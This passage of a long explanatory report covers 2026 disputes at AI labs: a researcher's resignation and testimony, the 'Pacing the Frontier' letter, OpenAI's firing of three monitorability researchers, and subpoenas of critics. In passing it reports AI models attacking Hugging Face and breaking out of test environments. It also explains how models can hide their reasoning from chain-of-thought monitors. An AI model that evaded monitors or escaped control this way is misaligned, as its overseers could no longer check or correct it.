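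On the conservative site Townhall, Bolt (2026) raised questions about the departure in *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*. Sceptics had noticed that The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his thread appeared, and that three AI policy accounts shared the thread within 15 minutes. This shows that he planned the announcement and told people about it in advance, as companies do with their own announcements. It would matter more if somebody had paid him or written his posts, but the claims about funding that circulated were poorly supported.

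Forlini (2026) complained in Fortune that he failed to answer the most important question, what anyone should do. He had in fact suggested a temporary ban, but he didn't explain how a government would enforce one or why Chinese companies would obey it, so readers who already agreed with him had little to act on.

### His testimony

On 5 October Coxon testified voluntarily before the New York City Council, which was considering ten bills on AI. He said that "on the current path" it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control", and that the result could be extinction. He also said AI could have tremendous benefits. Daniel Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, testified by video under subpoena. Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three", according to *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026).

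Coxon was more specific about the companies than he had been in September. He told the council that AI now writes most of their code and that staff no longer check it very carefully. He attributed this to a start-up mentality of moving fast and fixing things later, which he thought was fine for a photo-sharing app. The claim about checking is the most useful thing he has said in public because the companies could confirm or refute it, for example by publishing how many AI-written changes a person read before approval and how many faults turned up afterwards.

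Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta testified too. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked each to quantify the worst-case risk, and none gave a number. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said it didn't matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". She said companies should not train models without an extremely strong case that people could control them. Menin called the answer "flippant at best", according to ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). Dwyer's standard is stricter than a number, if OpenAI keeps to it. But making an extremely strong case that people can control a model means claiming that the chance of losing control is very low, so the company still has to estimate that chance.

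### What a sacrifice proves

People who trusted Coxon often mentioned the money he gave up, but nobody has published the amount. At the median pay for engineers at Anthropic, half a year's equity would be worth about $140,000, and someone in his job may well have earned more. He also said he was leaving the industry altogether, which could cost him far more over a career.

A sacrifice like this is good evidence that a person means what they say. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader initially thinks there is a 50% chance that Coxon is sincere, and that a sincere researcher in his position would give up the equity 40% of the time and an insincere one 5% of the time. The sacrifice is then eight times as likely if he is sincere, so the reader should raise that 50% to about 89%.

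The same calculation gives no such result for extinction. A sincere researcher would give up the equity just as readily if his fears were mistaken, because he wouldn't know they were. The sacrifice by itself therefore isn't evidence about whether AI will kill everyone. It does let the reader count Coxon's view as one more honest opinion from an informed person, but surveys had already collected thousands of such opinions, which conflict with one another.

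Coxon said that people inside the companies privately fear extinction. As a pretraining researcher, he was well placed to know, and the main reason to doubt him was that he might be exaggerating. Hubinger, Marks and Benton then supported his account of his colleagues' fears under their own names, while still working at Anthropic. They had more to lose than he did by embarrassing the company, and perhaps more to gain if alarm made its models look powerful. Many people took Hubinger's post for advertising, but it would have been hard to read Coxon's that way because he had left without any Anthropic shares.

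What he said mostly went against his financial interests. He still held shares in OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, which might benefit if only Anthropic were damaged. But he accused both companies, and the ban he suggested would probably make those shares less valuable.

Using sacrifice as a test of credibility also favours one side of the argument. A researcher who thinks the danger is small has no reason to resign over it, so they can't prove their sincerity by giving up a salary. If the public believes only people who have made such a sacrifice, it will hear mostly from those who think the danger is serious.

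One of the bills before the New York council would weaken the test further. Menin proposed giving whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay after a report, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Such rewards bring in reports from people who can't afford to lose their pay. They also give those people a financial motive, so officials would have to rely more on documents and less on the whistleblower's character. Coxon had reported no violation, so he would have received nothing under the bill.

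### The letters of 2023

The Future of Life Institute published the first of the well-known letters about catastrophic risk on 22 March 2023. It asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the best model, for at least six months, and asked governments to step in if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk. No leading company paused, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. Sam Altman said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed.

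The letter also cited *Stochastic Parrots*, the paper behind Timnit Gebru's departure from Google. Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and a fourth co-author objected that the signatories were worrying about imaginary future minds and ignoring the companies that were already exploiting workers and collecting other people's data.

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement didn't ask anyone to stop anything, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it. Andrew Ng responded in *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!* that he respected some of the signatories but wanted a conversation about realistic risks. About a week after the statement, Britain announced the first international summit on AI safety. Governments had already been worried about ChatGPT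 for months, so they might have met without the statement.

Employees could sign the statement safely because their boss had signed it too, but signing the pause letter meant asking their employer to stop its main work.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

"Pacing the Frontier" made a request somewhere between these two. It was published on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The signatories warned that AI might start to advance so quickly that people could no longer understand or control it. They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

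The letter launched with 1,134 signatures from employees of leading AI companies, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. By 2 August it had 1,324, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The signatories included Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed it as companies.

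On the evening of the launch Andrew Trask, a researcher, compared the signatures with the number of employees listed on LinkedIn. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces his count:

| Company | Signatures | Listed employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

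These shares understate support among researchers, because the totals include salespeople, lawyers and others whom the organisers probably didn't approach. The views of the other 96% are also unknown. Some presumably disagreed, and some may never have seen the letter.

Signing a letter is safer when many colleagues sign too. If a company were prepared to dismiss three people over a letter, each signatory would face a 30% chance of losing their job if ten employees had signed, and less than 1% if 350 had. Managers wouldn't choose at random, and a junior employee might still worry about being one of the three. Executive support removes most of that worry, because a manager could hardly punish someone for agreeing with the chief scientist. When 13 people signed the "Right to Warn" letter in 2024, six withheld their names. In 2026 an OpenAI employee known online as roon said he had signed with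 his real name, and that the organisers had replaced it with his pseudonym because they thought it was cooler.

But a signature that carries no risk is weaker evidence of how strongly a person feels. An employee may sign because colleagues have, or because the chief executive will see the list. About nine in ten of Anthropic's listed employees didn't sign even though Amodei had, so the pressure can't have been overwhelming. The letter is better evidence of how many people hold a mild version of the view than of how many would give anything up for it.

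### What the signatories disagreed about

The organisers got so many signatures partly by choosing words that people could interpret differently. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but said it would be negligent to have no plan for one. Another OpenAI employee wrote that he was "not in favor of stopping". Leo Gao, a safety researcher there, wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race" and had to coordinate to slow down. Their colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon urgently want a slowdown, or even an indefinite ban on AI development.

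Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy and had talked to many of the signatories, as saying "they don't want a pause". That may be true of most of them, but some evidently do want one.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, went through the letter clause by clause. He thought a phrase about buying time to "address emerging risks" was ambiguous. An ordinary reader would think of models breaking out of test environments, as they had that month, while many signatories meant machines that could outcompete humanity. He would have written that society may need the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control. Mowshowitz agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but defended it, because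 many people would not have signed a letter that used the word "stop".

Both are probably right about the effect. A vaguer letter attracts more signers, but each additional signer makes it less clear what they all believe. An official who read this one could safely conclude that many AI workers wanted the ability to slow down, but it would be a mistake to cite the 1,324 signers as supporters of any particular law.

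Another critic, the economist Christian Catalini, asked why China would wait if American companies slowed down. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote of the signatories' employers, "They could just stop." According to the letter, competition prevents any company from stopping alone. This defence is reasonable for an engineer, but less so for Amodei, who decides what Anthropic trains and could at least slow it down somewhat. Others suspected large companies of wanting rules that would keep smaller ones out, but nobody has shown that this was the motive.

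Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, complained on the day of the launch that rival companies' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", though his own chief scientist had signed the first letter. Four days earlier, 235 companies had signed a different letter, which defended models that anyone can download. OpenAI later joined them, and so supported both letters. A company can consistently want both open models and a way to slow frontier development, but open models make slowing it harder because no agreement between companies can slow down people who already have a copy.

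### What politicians did

The Next Web reported that Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, linked the July letter to a proposed bill on an AI "kill switch". Coxon's resignation got a quicker response. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits it with getting three senators from opposite ends of the debate to back the same bill. Within days, Amodei, Altman and Musk all said AI development needed to slow down.

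On 23 September Sanders introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Violators could get up to 20 years in prison, which Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* compares to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Sanders had proposed a ban before Coxon resigned, so the resignation gave him a larger audience for it.

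President Trump called fears about AI a "hoax". In late September he signed an agreement with the companies. Its steps were voluntary, and ABC News said it largely let the companies police themselves. The July signatories had asked for much more, an international effort with government support. New York's bills went further than the agreement, and one would require outside validation of some AI systems before anyone could use them in the city. But a city council can't set the pace of frontier AI development, and SpaceX's AI unit ignored the council's subpoena to the hearing.

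One reader of Mowshowitz's post argued that employees' letters work when they pressure their own managers, as when OpenAI's staff demanded Altman's return in 2023, but that a letter to Washington would achieve little. Another, who sometimes talks to policymakers, said such letters are very useful because they give officials cover to act. The record so far fits both comments, since the companies changed their statements much faster than the federal government changed its actions.

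### Speaking out or working quietly inside

Signing a letter lets employees speak publicly without resigning, but only in words that hundreds of colleagues will accept. In 2025, safety researchers argued online about whether people who privately wanted everyone to stop should say so openly while still working for an AI company. Soares thought they should, but Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had signed the 2024 letter, thought speaking out would often do more harm than good.

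Nanda first said that he didn't hold the view people wanted him to express. He thought a worldwide ban was politically unrealistic and likely to go badly if governments tried it, so he preferred to argue for policies with a better chance of succeeding. He asked critics to consider that a quiet researcher may simply disagree with them. If researchers who did want a ban said so publicly, he expected their statement either to go unnoticed or to annoy the people they hoped to influence inside the company. Senior managers might start to see safety researchers in general as troublemakers, and then listen less when they asked for a safer training method. He recommended writing internal memos and showing colleagues the most alarming real examples of model behavior.

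Soares replied that politicians look to the companies to judge whether the danger is real. If researchers there say only that AI carries risks, while privately wishing somebody would shut down the whole industry, officials reasonably conclude that things are under control. He said elected officials had told him they noticed the silence. He thought people could say they wanted a ban even if it wasn't achievable, because saying so would show how serious they thought the situation was. He also thought that even a dozen respected people at one company could change what their colleagues felt able to say.

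They also disagreed about interviews. Nanda said that a large company's press office often insists on checking a podcast before release. An employee who said something inflammatory would probably lose permission to do more interviews, and would risk dismissal only by repeatedly defying instructions. He considered this normal for a big company and thought audiences should assume employees aren't telling them everything, though he admitted that some of his own listeners might draw the wrong conclusion. Soares thought that a researcher who couldn't mention even in passing that the race was reckless would do better to resign and give that as the reason. He argued that having safety researchers helps companies justify the race, so the researchers' silence does more than protect their own influence.

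Nanda doubted that mass resignations would hurt the companies much. A lot of ordinary work on models, such as stopping them from flattering users, can look like safety research to a politician, and the people doing it would stay. He also warned against judging a whole company by its press office, since the managers who decide how to train a model are different people with different concerns.

A researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind said he used to agree with Nanda but had changed his mind. At OpenAI he had vaguely feared speaking publicly, even when he hardly cared whether he kept the job, and in hindsight he often couldn't identify anything specific to fear. He had come to think that most people at such companies took their cues from one another about what was acceptable, so a few who spoke honestly could change a great deal. One Anthropic employee, by contrast, regularly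 told colleagues that AI development was reckless and found that it did him little harm, though he wouldn't have expected the same elsewhere.

The events of 2026 support parts of each case. Nanda had said he would be shocked if more than 50 employees could be persuaded to call for everyone to stop. His prediction still stands, because "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,300 people signed, including Nanda, asked for much less than that. Soares can point to Hubinger, who said publicly that his company, Anthropic, had no plan for controlling superintelligence. Its chief executive then sided with Coxon. But managers at Anthropic say similar things themselves, so a Google employee can infer very little from this about what would happen at Google.

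The quiet approach seems to have failed in the one case where the correspondence became public. The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about monitoring did what Nanda recommends, and by their account the company added no extra security. But people outside a company only hear about a private warning when it fails badly enough for someone to leak it. If a memo at DeepMind persuaded a manager to delay a model, neither the memo nor the delay would be public, and the researcher who wrote it couldn't cite it to defend staying.

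The choice also depends on what a person would lose by leaving. Hinton could reach a Senate briefing without Google's help. A researcher who helps decide how a company trains its models would give up real influence, while a new employee would give up hardly any but may have no savings and a visa tied to the job. The researcher who changed his mind suggested that people who are unsure look for things they could say where firing them would make the company look plainly unjust. Being fired would then help their cause, so the advice is sound for someone who could manage without the job.

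## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026

In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They hadn't set out to provoke the company, and they wrote afterwards that they would much rather have stayed out of the news. OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information. The researchers say they were doing their jobs, which included talking to outside safety organisations.

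OpenAI dismissed the three researchers on 1 October, and The Wall Street Journal broke the story the same day. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), the first version of the story named nobody, and the newspaper added the names later from anonymous sources. A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to three of the company's oversight bodies.

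### What the three worked on

All three researchers worked on ways to tell what an AI model is doing. The newest models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer, and a person or another program can check it for signs of cheating. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had access to such reasoning. *Monitorability* is how well this checking works. It gets worse if a model learns to leave its real reasons out of the text, or if its designers let it do more of its thinking in numbers that nobody can read.

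Before joining OpenAI, the three had started a position paper on the subject with researchers from across the industry. At OpenAI, Korbak co-wrote the company's safety strategy and investigated why monitorability had dropped in its Astra-class models. He was also METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni, a founding member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tested models for misalignment and helped with the same investigation. He was also trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable. Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute and co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, written arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She takes credit for the term "pacing", which the July petition popularised. By the time of the letter, 394 OpenAI employees had signed that petition.

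Some of this work could have cost OpenAI money. A promise to keep models monitorable would rule out designs that perform better but whose reasoning can't be monitored, and a competitor that made no such promise could use them. This gives OpenAI a possible motive for dismissing the three. But they weren't contradicting its official position, since its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had said publicly that he wanted to prevent a race towards models that nobody can monitor.

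### Phones and Signal chats

On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, published an article about a secret technique behind Astra that reportedly improved the model's performance but made its reasoning harder for people to see. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises the Wall Street Journal's later investigation, reports that OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and set out to find the source. OpenAI suspected the three researchers of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. That month the security team called them into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

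The team found chats with Greenblatt that used disappearing messages, which are deleted after a set time. Constantin attributes these chats to all three researchers, while the Free Press Journal attributes them to only some of the three. The Wall Street Journal reported the phone checks, and the researchers' letter didn't mention phones or Signal.

California generally forbids employers from demanding workers' private messages but makes an exception for investigations of misconduct, so the request was probably lawful. OpenAI also had reason to worry about spying, because weeks earlier authorities had arrested a Saudi engineer at the company on suspicion of bugging a room where executives met.

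Greenblatt had worked in OpenAI's offices that summer as one of the outside investigators, so Korbak and Balesni had an obvious reason to be in touch with him. But that would not have entitled them to tell him how Astra worked, if they did so.

Disappearing messages look suspicious, although many people use them for all their conversations for ordinary privacy. Here the deleted messages would have been the best evidence, and without them neither OpenAI nor the researchers can show whether anyone sent a secret. Greenblatt could say what he received, but anyone who had received trade secrets would have good reason to deny it.

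### OpenAI's account

In its first statement, OpenAI accused the three of having "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". After they published their letter, the company replied on X that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). OpenAI added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

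OpenAI gave Forlini (2026) slightly more detail for *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. It said it had found a pattern of misconduct that included a number of violations, but it didn't say what the violations were or which of the three researchers had committed them. It also didn't connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

Each of the three has described a more specific reason. Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He says the company told him, only orally, that the problem was the way he had communicated with METR. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. Balesni says he lost his job for "speaking too much to third-party safety organisations". OpenAI hasn't publicly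 confirmed any of these conversations.

The two sides may contradict each other less than they seem to. If OpenAI fired Korbak for sending METR something without permission, the company could truthfully say that it had punished the way he handled information and not his opinions, while he could truthfully say that he had lost his job for talking to a safety organisation. The key question is whether he had permission, and neither side has published the rules that would show it.

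### The researchers' answers

Nobody disputes that Korbak was supposed to talk to METR. The letter is more cautious about how he did it, saying that he "made every effort" to follow OpenAI's policies as they then stood, during an unprecedented investigation and while the company was still writing its internal policies. This describes his intentions and leaves open the possibility that he broke a rule. Because the rules kept changing, it may also be the most anyone could honestly say.

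The three deny ever giving OpenAI's confidential information to anyone. But Balesni did share material outside the company, since they wrote in the letter that he took care to remove sensitive details first. They added that he kept his managers informed and discussed the project with board members and senior executives, who he understood were supportive. But supporting a project is not the same as permitting someone to send a particular document, and people can disagree about whether an edited document is still sensitive. If a draft commitment asked companies not to use a certain technique, for example, a competitor might guess that OpenAI was already using it. A reviewer who compared the edited documents with the originals could probably settle this part of the dispute in a day or two.

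Only Wang has publicly explained the access to the executive's email. She said she had permission to use the account for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it. IT didn't, and she couldn't remove it herself. Her inbox mixed the executive's messages with her own without showing whose they were. She opened a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes, and asked IT again to remove her access.

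Her account is the easiest to check, because OpenAI should still have her request to IT, her message to the executive and a record of which emails she opened. If her account is complete, dismissal was a harsh response to one wrong click and an IT department's mistake. The phrase "pattern of misconduct" would then be hard to apply to her, unless OpenAI has evidence of other misconduct. Employers often avoid discussing individual dismissals for fear of being sued, so OpenAI's silence isn't an admission.

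The three deny being the source for The Information's article and say they don't know who was. OpenAI may have started by looking for the leaker, but in its published explanations it doesn't accuse them of leaking to the press. The three argue that they had no motive, because the article undermined their own attempt to agree limits on unmonitorable designs with other companies. This is plausible, since companies would be less willing to discuss their designs if the details kept reaching reporters. But it is fairly weak evidence, because somebody else who disliked the technique might have leaked it to force a public argument.

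The three also mentioned rumours about a memo to the board that somebody had shared. They wrote that OpenAI never asked them about it and that the suspicion is mistaken. If the company relied on the memo when it fired them and never gave them a chance to answer, it can't fairly call its investigation thorough. But no public evidence shows that it did rely on the memo.

### Was it retaliation?

Employers rarely write down that they are punishing somebody for raising concerns, so outsiders have to infer the motive from the circumstances.

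The timing fits both explanations. METR published its report on the Hugging Face attack on 26 August, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar. The Information's article appeared on 1 September, and OpenAI questioned the researchers that month. On 12 September Sam Altman promised outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, and less than three weeks later METR's main technical contact had lost his job. The sequence looks bad for OpenAI, but a company looking for a leak would also have acted in September. The timing would be stronger evidence against OpenAI if one of the three had made a particular complaint shortly before the investigation began. Their letter describes years of safety work and internal disagreement, but no such complaint. The 90-day presumption that some reformers want in whistleblower law would also need a specific date to count from.

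A second test is whether OpenAI treated other employees the same way. OpenAI's explanation would look much weaker if the company had only warned engineers outside the safety teams for using disappearing messages with outside contacts, and stronger if it had fired salespeople for the same thing. No public information shows how many phones the company inspected, or whose.

It matters how the company chose the three researchers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a third of all employees use disappearing messages with people outside the company, and that the security team inspects nine phones, all belonging to staff who work with safety organisations. The team would expect to find three offenders, all in safety work, while hundreds of others went unnoticed. This could happen even if nobody disliked safety research, because people whose jobs involve talking to outsiders are the natural suspects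 in any search for a leak.

OpenAI calls its policies "clear", but the three researchers say the company was still developing them. Firing people under a vague rule isn't necessarily retaliation, but a vague rule makes it easier for an employer to single out people it already wants to lose. OpenAI could largely settle the dispute by publishing the policy and the date staff first received it. That would probably matter more for Korbak and Balesni than for Wang, because hardly anyone would need a written policy to know that they shouldn't read an executive's email. Wang says she didn't mean to.

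Finally, it is unclear who chose dismissal over a warning, although the security team ran the inspections and the head of safety gave Korbak the news. This matters because an executive who had argued with the three about Astra's design would have had a personal reason to be severe, while a panel that knew nothing of the argument would not. The oversight bodies that received the letter could ask for the minutes.

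The researchers allege retaliation, but nobody has documented it. Based on the public evidence, OpenAI most likely looked for a leak for ordinary reasons and found three people whose work kept them in constant contact with outsiders. It may then have punished them more severely than it would have punished others, but that is a guess until OpenAI releases comparable cases.

### Two earlier dismissals

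OpenAI had fired safety staff before. In April 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, citing a person with knowledge of the matter. Aschenbrenner was on the "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI more capable than people, and was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had joined the failed attempt to remove Altman five months earlier. Izmailov worked on reasoning and had spent time on the safety team. Their dismissals also followed an internal investigation, according to Silicon UK.

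Aschenbrenner disputed the accusation, saying he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He had also sent the board a memo criticising the company's security. OpenAI told The New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he had raised were not why he left.

Aschenbrenner's case resembles Balesni's, since both men admitted sharing something and denied that it was sensitive. It also weakens the three researchers' complaint in the 2026 letter that OpenAI might now dismiss people for conduct it had considered normal a month earlier. More than two years before, OpenAI had dismissed Aschenbrenner over a document sent to outside researchers, so anyone on the safety teams who remembered that had some warning. But a critic could count him as the first of several safety researchers whom the company removed under the same kind of rule. Wang seems to take this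 view, since she wrote that the three were "not the first to be pushed out of OpenAI under suspicious circumstances".

In the other case, Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president who led product policy, had opposed an "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce more explicit material. She warned that it would harm users and that the company's safeguards against child exploitation weren't good enough, according to Demand Progress' *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026), a press release from a group that campaigns for such laws. OpenAI fired her in early January 2026. It accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false", according to Newser's *OpenAI Fires VP Who Wasn't on Board With 'Adult Mode'* (2026). The company praised her work and said that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

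Outsiders can say even less about this dismissal. Discrimination is a serious reason to dismiss an executive, and someone who opposed a product could still have discriminated. The timing is suggestive, since she was dismissed shortly before a launch she had resisted. But a senior policy executive at a company that releases products every few weeks will nearly always have objected to something recently, so a dismissal at almost any time would have looked suspicious.

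### Fear among colleagues, and three requests

Korbak and colleagues wrote that the dismissals, and OpenAI's statements about them, had made their former coworkers afraid to speak. They said that staff used to disagree openly and that managers had encouraged them to consult outside experts. People who have just lost their jobs may overestimate how frightened everyone else is, and they could publish this account without a current employee confirming it. But they had worked at OpenAI until the week before and presumably still heard from friends there.

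An unexplained dismissal can also frighten more people than a strict rule does. An employee who knows that OpenAI forbids Signal can email METR instead, but one who knows only that three colleagues were dismissed over something to do with outsiders may not write at all. Some secrecy about personnel matters is unavoidable, but OpenAI could have told staff what they were allowed to do without discussing the three researchers' conduct.

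The letter ends with three requests. The first is that OpenAI keep Altman's promise to give outside evaluators access like that of employees, and not use the dismissals as a pretext to restrict them. The second is that the company avoid any development that makes its models harder to monitor, for as long as it relies on monitoring to keep them safe. The third is that it publicly reaffirm that staff may raise concerns inside and outside the company, and write down how employees may work with safety organisations.

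They didn't ask for their jobs back or for an inquiry into their case. Their last request would be the easiest to grant. If OpenAI's policies are as clear as it says, publishing the part about outside organisations would take very little work and would give nervous colleagues something to rely on. The request about monitorability is much harder to grant, because it might mean giving up a better model while competitors released theirs.

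Nothing public suggests that OpenAI has used the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR. The company's December promise to the White House should bring in more auditors, but it is still uncertain how freely they could publish.

Formal access of this kind doesn't fully replace what Korbak did. Auditors see what their contract allows, while a researcher inside the company can tell them which records exist and which questions are worth asking. If his former colleagues become more careful about such conversations, OpenAI could have more auditors than before and still reveal less to them, and a count of contracts wouldn't show the loss.

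### The letter from Congress

On 29 October the twenty House Democrats who wrote to Altman about the ignored security warnings also asked about the dismissals. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. The lawmakers sent 11 sets of questions in all and wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

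The lawmakers' questions were sensible, and the one about other dismissals comes closest to testing for equal treatment. But the lawmakers prejudged the case when they called the three "apparent whistleblowers" whom OpenAI had fired "for sharing information with an outside AI safety group". In their letter, the researchers said they had been doing assigned work and didn't call themselves whistleblowers. They deny sharing anything confidential. Whether they count as whistleblowers could matter in court, because even the federal whistleblower proposals would probably not cover a Signal message to a researcher at a nonprofit.

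The promise the Democrats wanted would also be hard for any company to make without exceptions, because safety information can include trade secrets such as Astra's design.

The Democrats' letter requested answers from OpenAI by 13 November, but without a subpoena they couldn't compel the company to reply. By early December, neither a reply from OpenAI nor a lawsuit by the three researchers had become public. OpenAI may have answered privately, and the researchers may be negotiating or still preparing a case.

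## Subpoenas and campaign money

OpenAI could ask its own safety researchers to unlock their phones because it employed them. It has no such power over nonprofit advocates, but in 2025 it used a lawsuit to demand private documents from several groups that had criticised it. Later that year, a political group backed by AI investors and executives set out to keep the sponsor of a New York AI safety law out of Congress.

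### What OpenAI asked for

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs its competitor xAI, sued OpenAI over its plan to become a more conventional for-profit business. In its counterclaims, OpenAI (2025) accused him of continued attacks, including a "fake takeover bid". A federal judge ruled in August 2025 that Musk had to face those claims, as NDTV reported. During *discovery*, when each side in a lawsuit collects evidence, OpenAI could also send outsiders *subpoenas*, or formal demands for documents, which recipients can challenge.

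OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to an NBC News count cited by Landymore in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands*. One of them was Encode, which had three full-time employees and had worked on California's SB 53. A sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena to the home of its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. Calvin waited until Governor Newsom had signed SB 53 before telling the full story on 10 October, because he didn't want a fight with OpenAI to distract from the bill, according to Goldman's *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (2025).

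OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, responded by publishing the company's nine requests, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *OpenAI #15*. Five were about dealings with Musk or with others OpenAI suspected of working with him, such as Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and the Future of Life Institute, and a sixth was about bids to buy OpenAI. The other three, which were not limited to those subjects, asked for the name of every Encode funder, with amounts and dates; all documents about OpenAI's governance; and all documents "concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI".

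The SB 53 request is the hardest to defend. The legislature was still debating the bill, which included protections for whistleblowers, and Mowshowitz noted that current and former OpenAI employees had probably talked to Encode about it. A full answer would have identified them to OpenAI. Kwon said that asking for "all" documents was standard language, which lawyers on both sides then negotiate down, and litigation often does work that way. But OpenAI's lawyers could have limited the SB 53 request from the start, as they did with the request about an open letter to OpenAI, which covered only Musk's involvement in the letter.

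### The suspicion about Musk

Kwon said that OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with someone who had a "commercial competitive interest" against it. Encode had filed an *amicus brief* (advice to the court from an outsider) supporting some of Musk's arguments. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's attorney Ann O'Leary told reporters that the groups kept avoiding the question of who funded them, and that their backers might own stakes in competitors worth billions of dollars.

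The suspicion had some basis. Musk had offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI and had reportedly tried to bring Zuckerberg into the bid, and he had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. He could easily afford to fund a few critics. But the evidence OpenAI has made public about the nonprofits is thin. In one case, OpenAI suspected a link to Musk because the chair of a critical group lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC.

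Encode and The Midas Project, a watchdog group that also received a subpoena, both deny taking money from Musk. Midas's founder, Tyler Johnston, had said that Musk ran xAI so badly that it made OpenAI look "saintly in comparison". Michael Page, a former litigator and OpenAI employee who had campaigned with several of the groups, said that Encode's brief included information about its funding, and that Midas and two other recipients hadn't filed briefs at all. All four opposed OpenAI's restructuring.

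Kwon thought it suspicious that a safety organisation would side with Musk. But many AI safety researchers opposed the restructuring because they expected it to weaken the nonprofit's control over the company. They would have opposed it whether or not Musk paid them, so their opposition was very weak evidence that he did.

The journalist Timothy Lee suggested a less sinister explanation than intimidation: OpenAI had hired aggressive lawyers and hadn't supervised them closely. No public evidence rules this out. But Lee's explanation would account for the original requests better than it would account for Kwon's response, since Kwon defended the requests as routine after seeing the objections.

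### The courts, and the cost

Calvin wrote that a magistrate judge had "chastised" OpenAI over its conduct in discovery. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that on 29 August 2025 the judge blocked further discovery into Musk's bid and Meta's role in it for the time being. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* quotes the court as reconsidering its earlier permission after "having seen the scope of the discovery". That supports the complaint that OpenAI asked for too much, but the judge was not ruling on the subpoenas to nonprofits.

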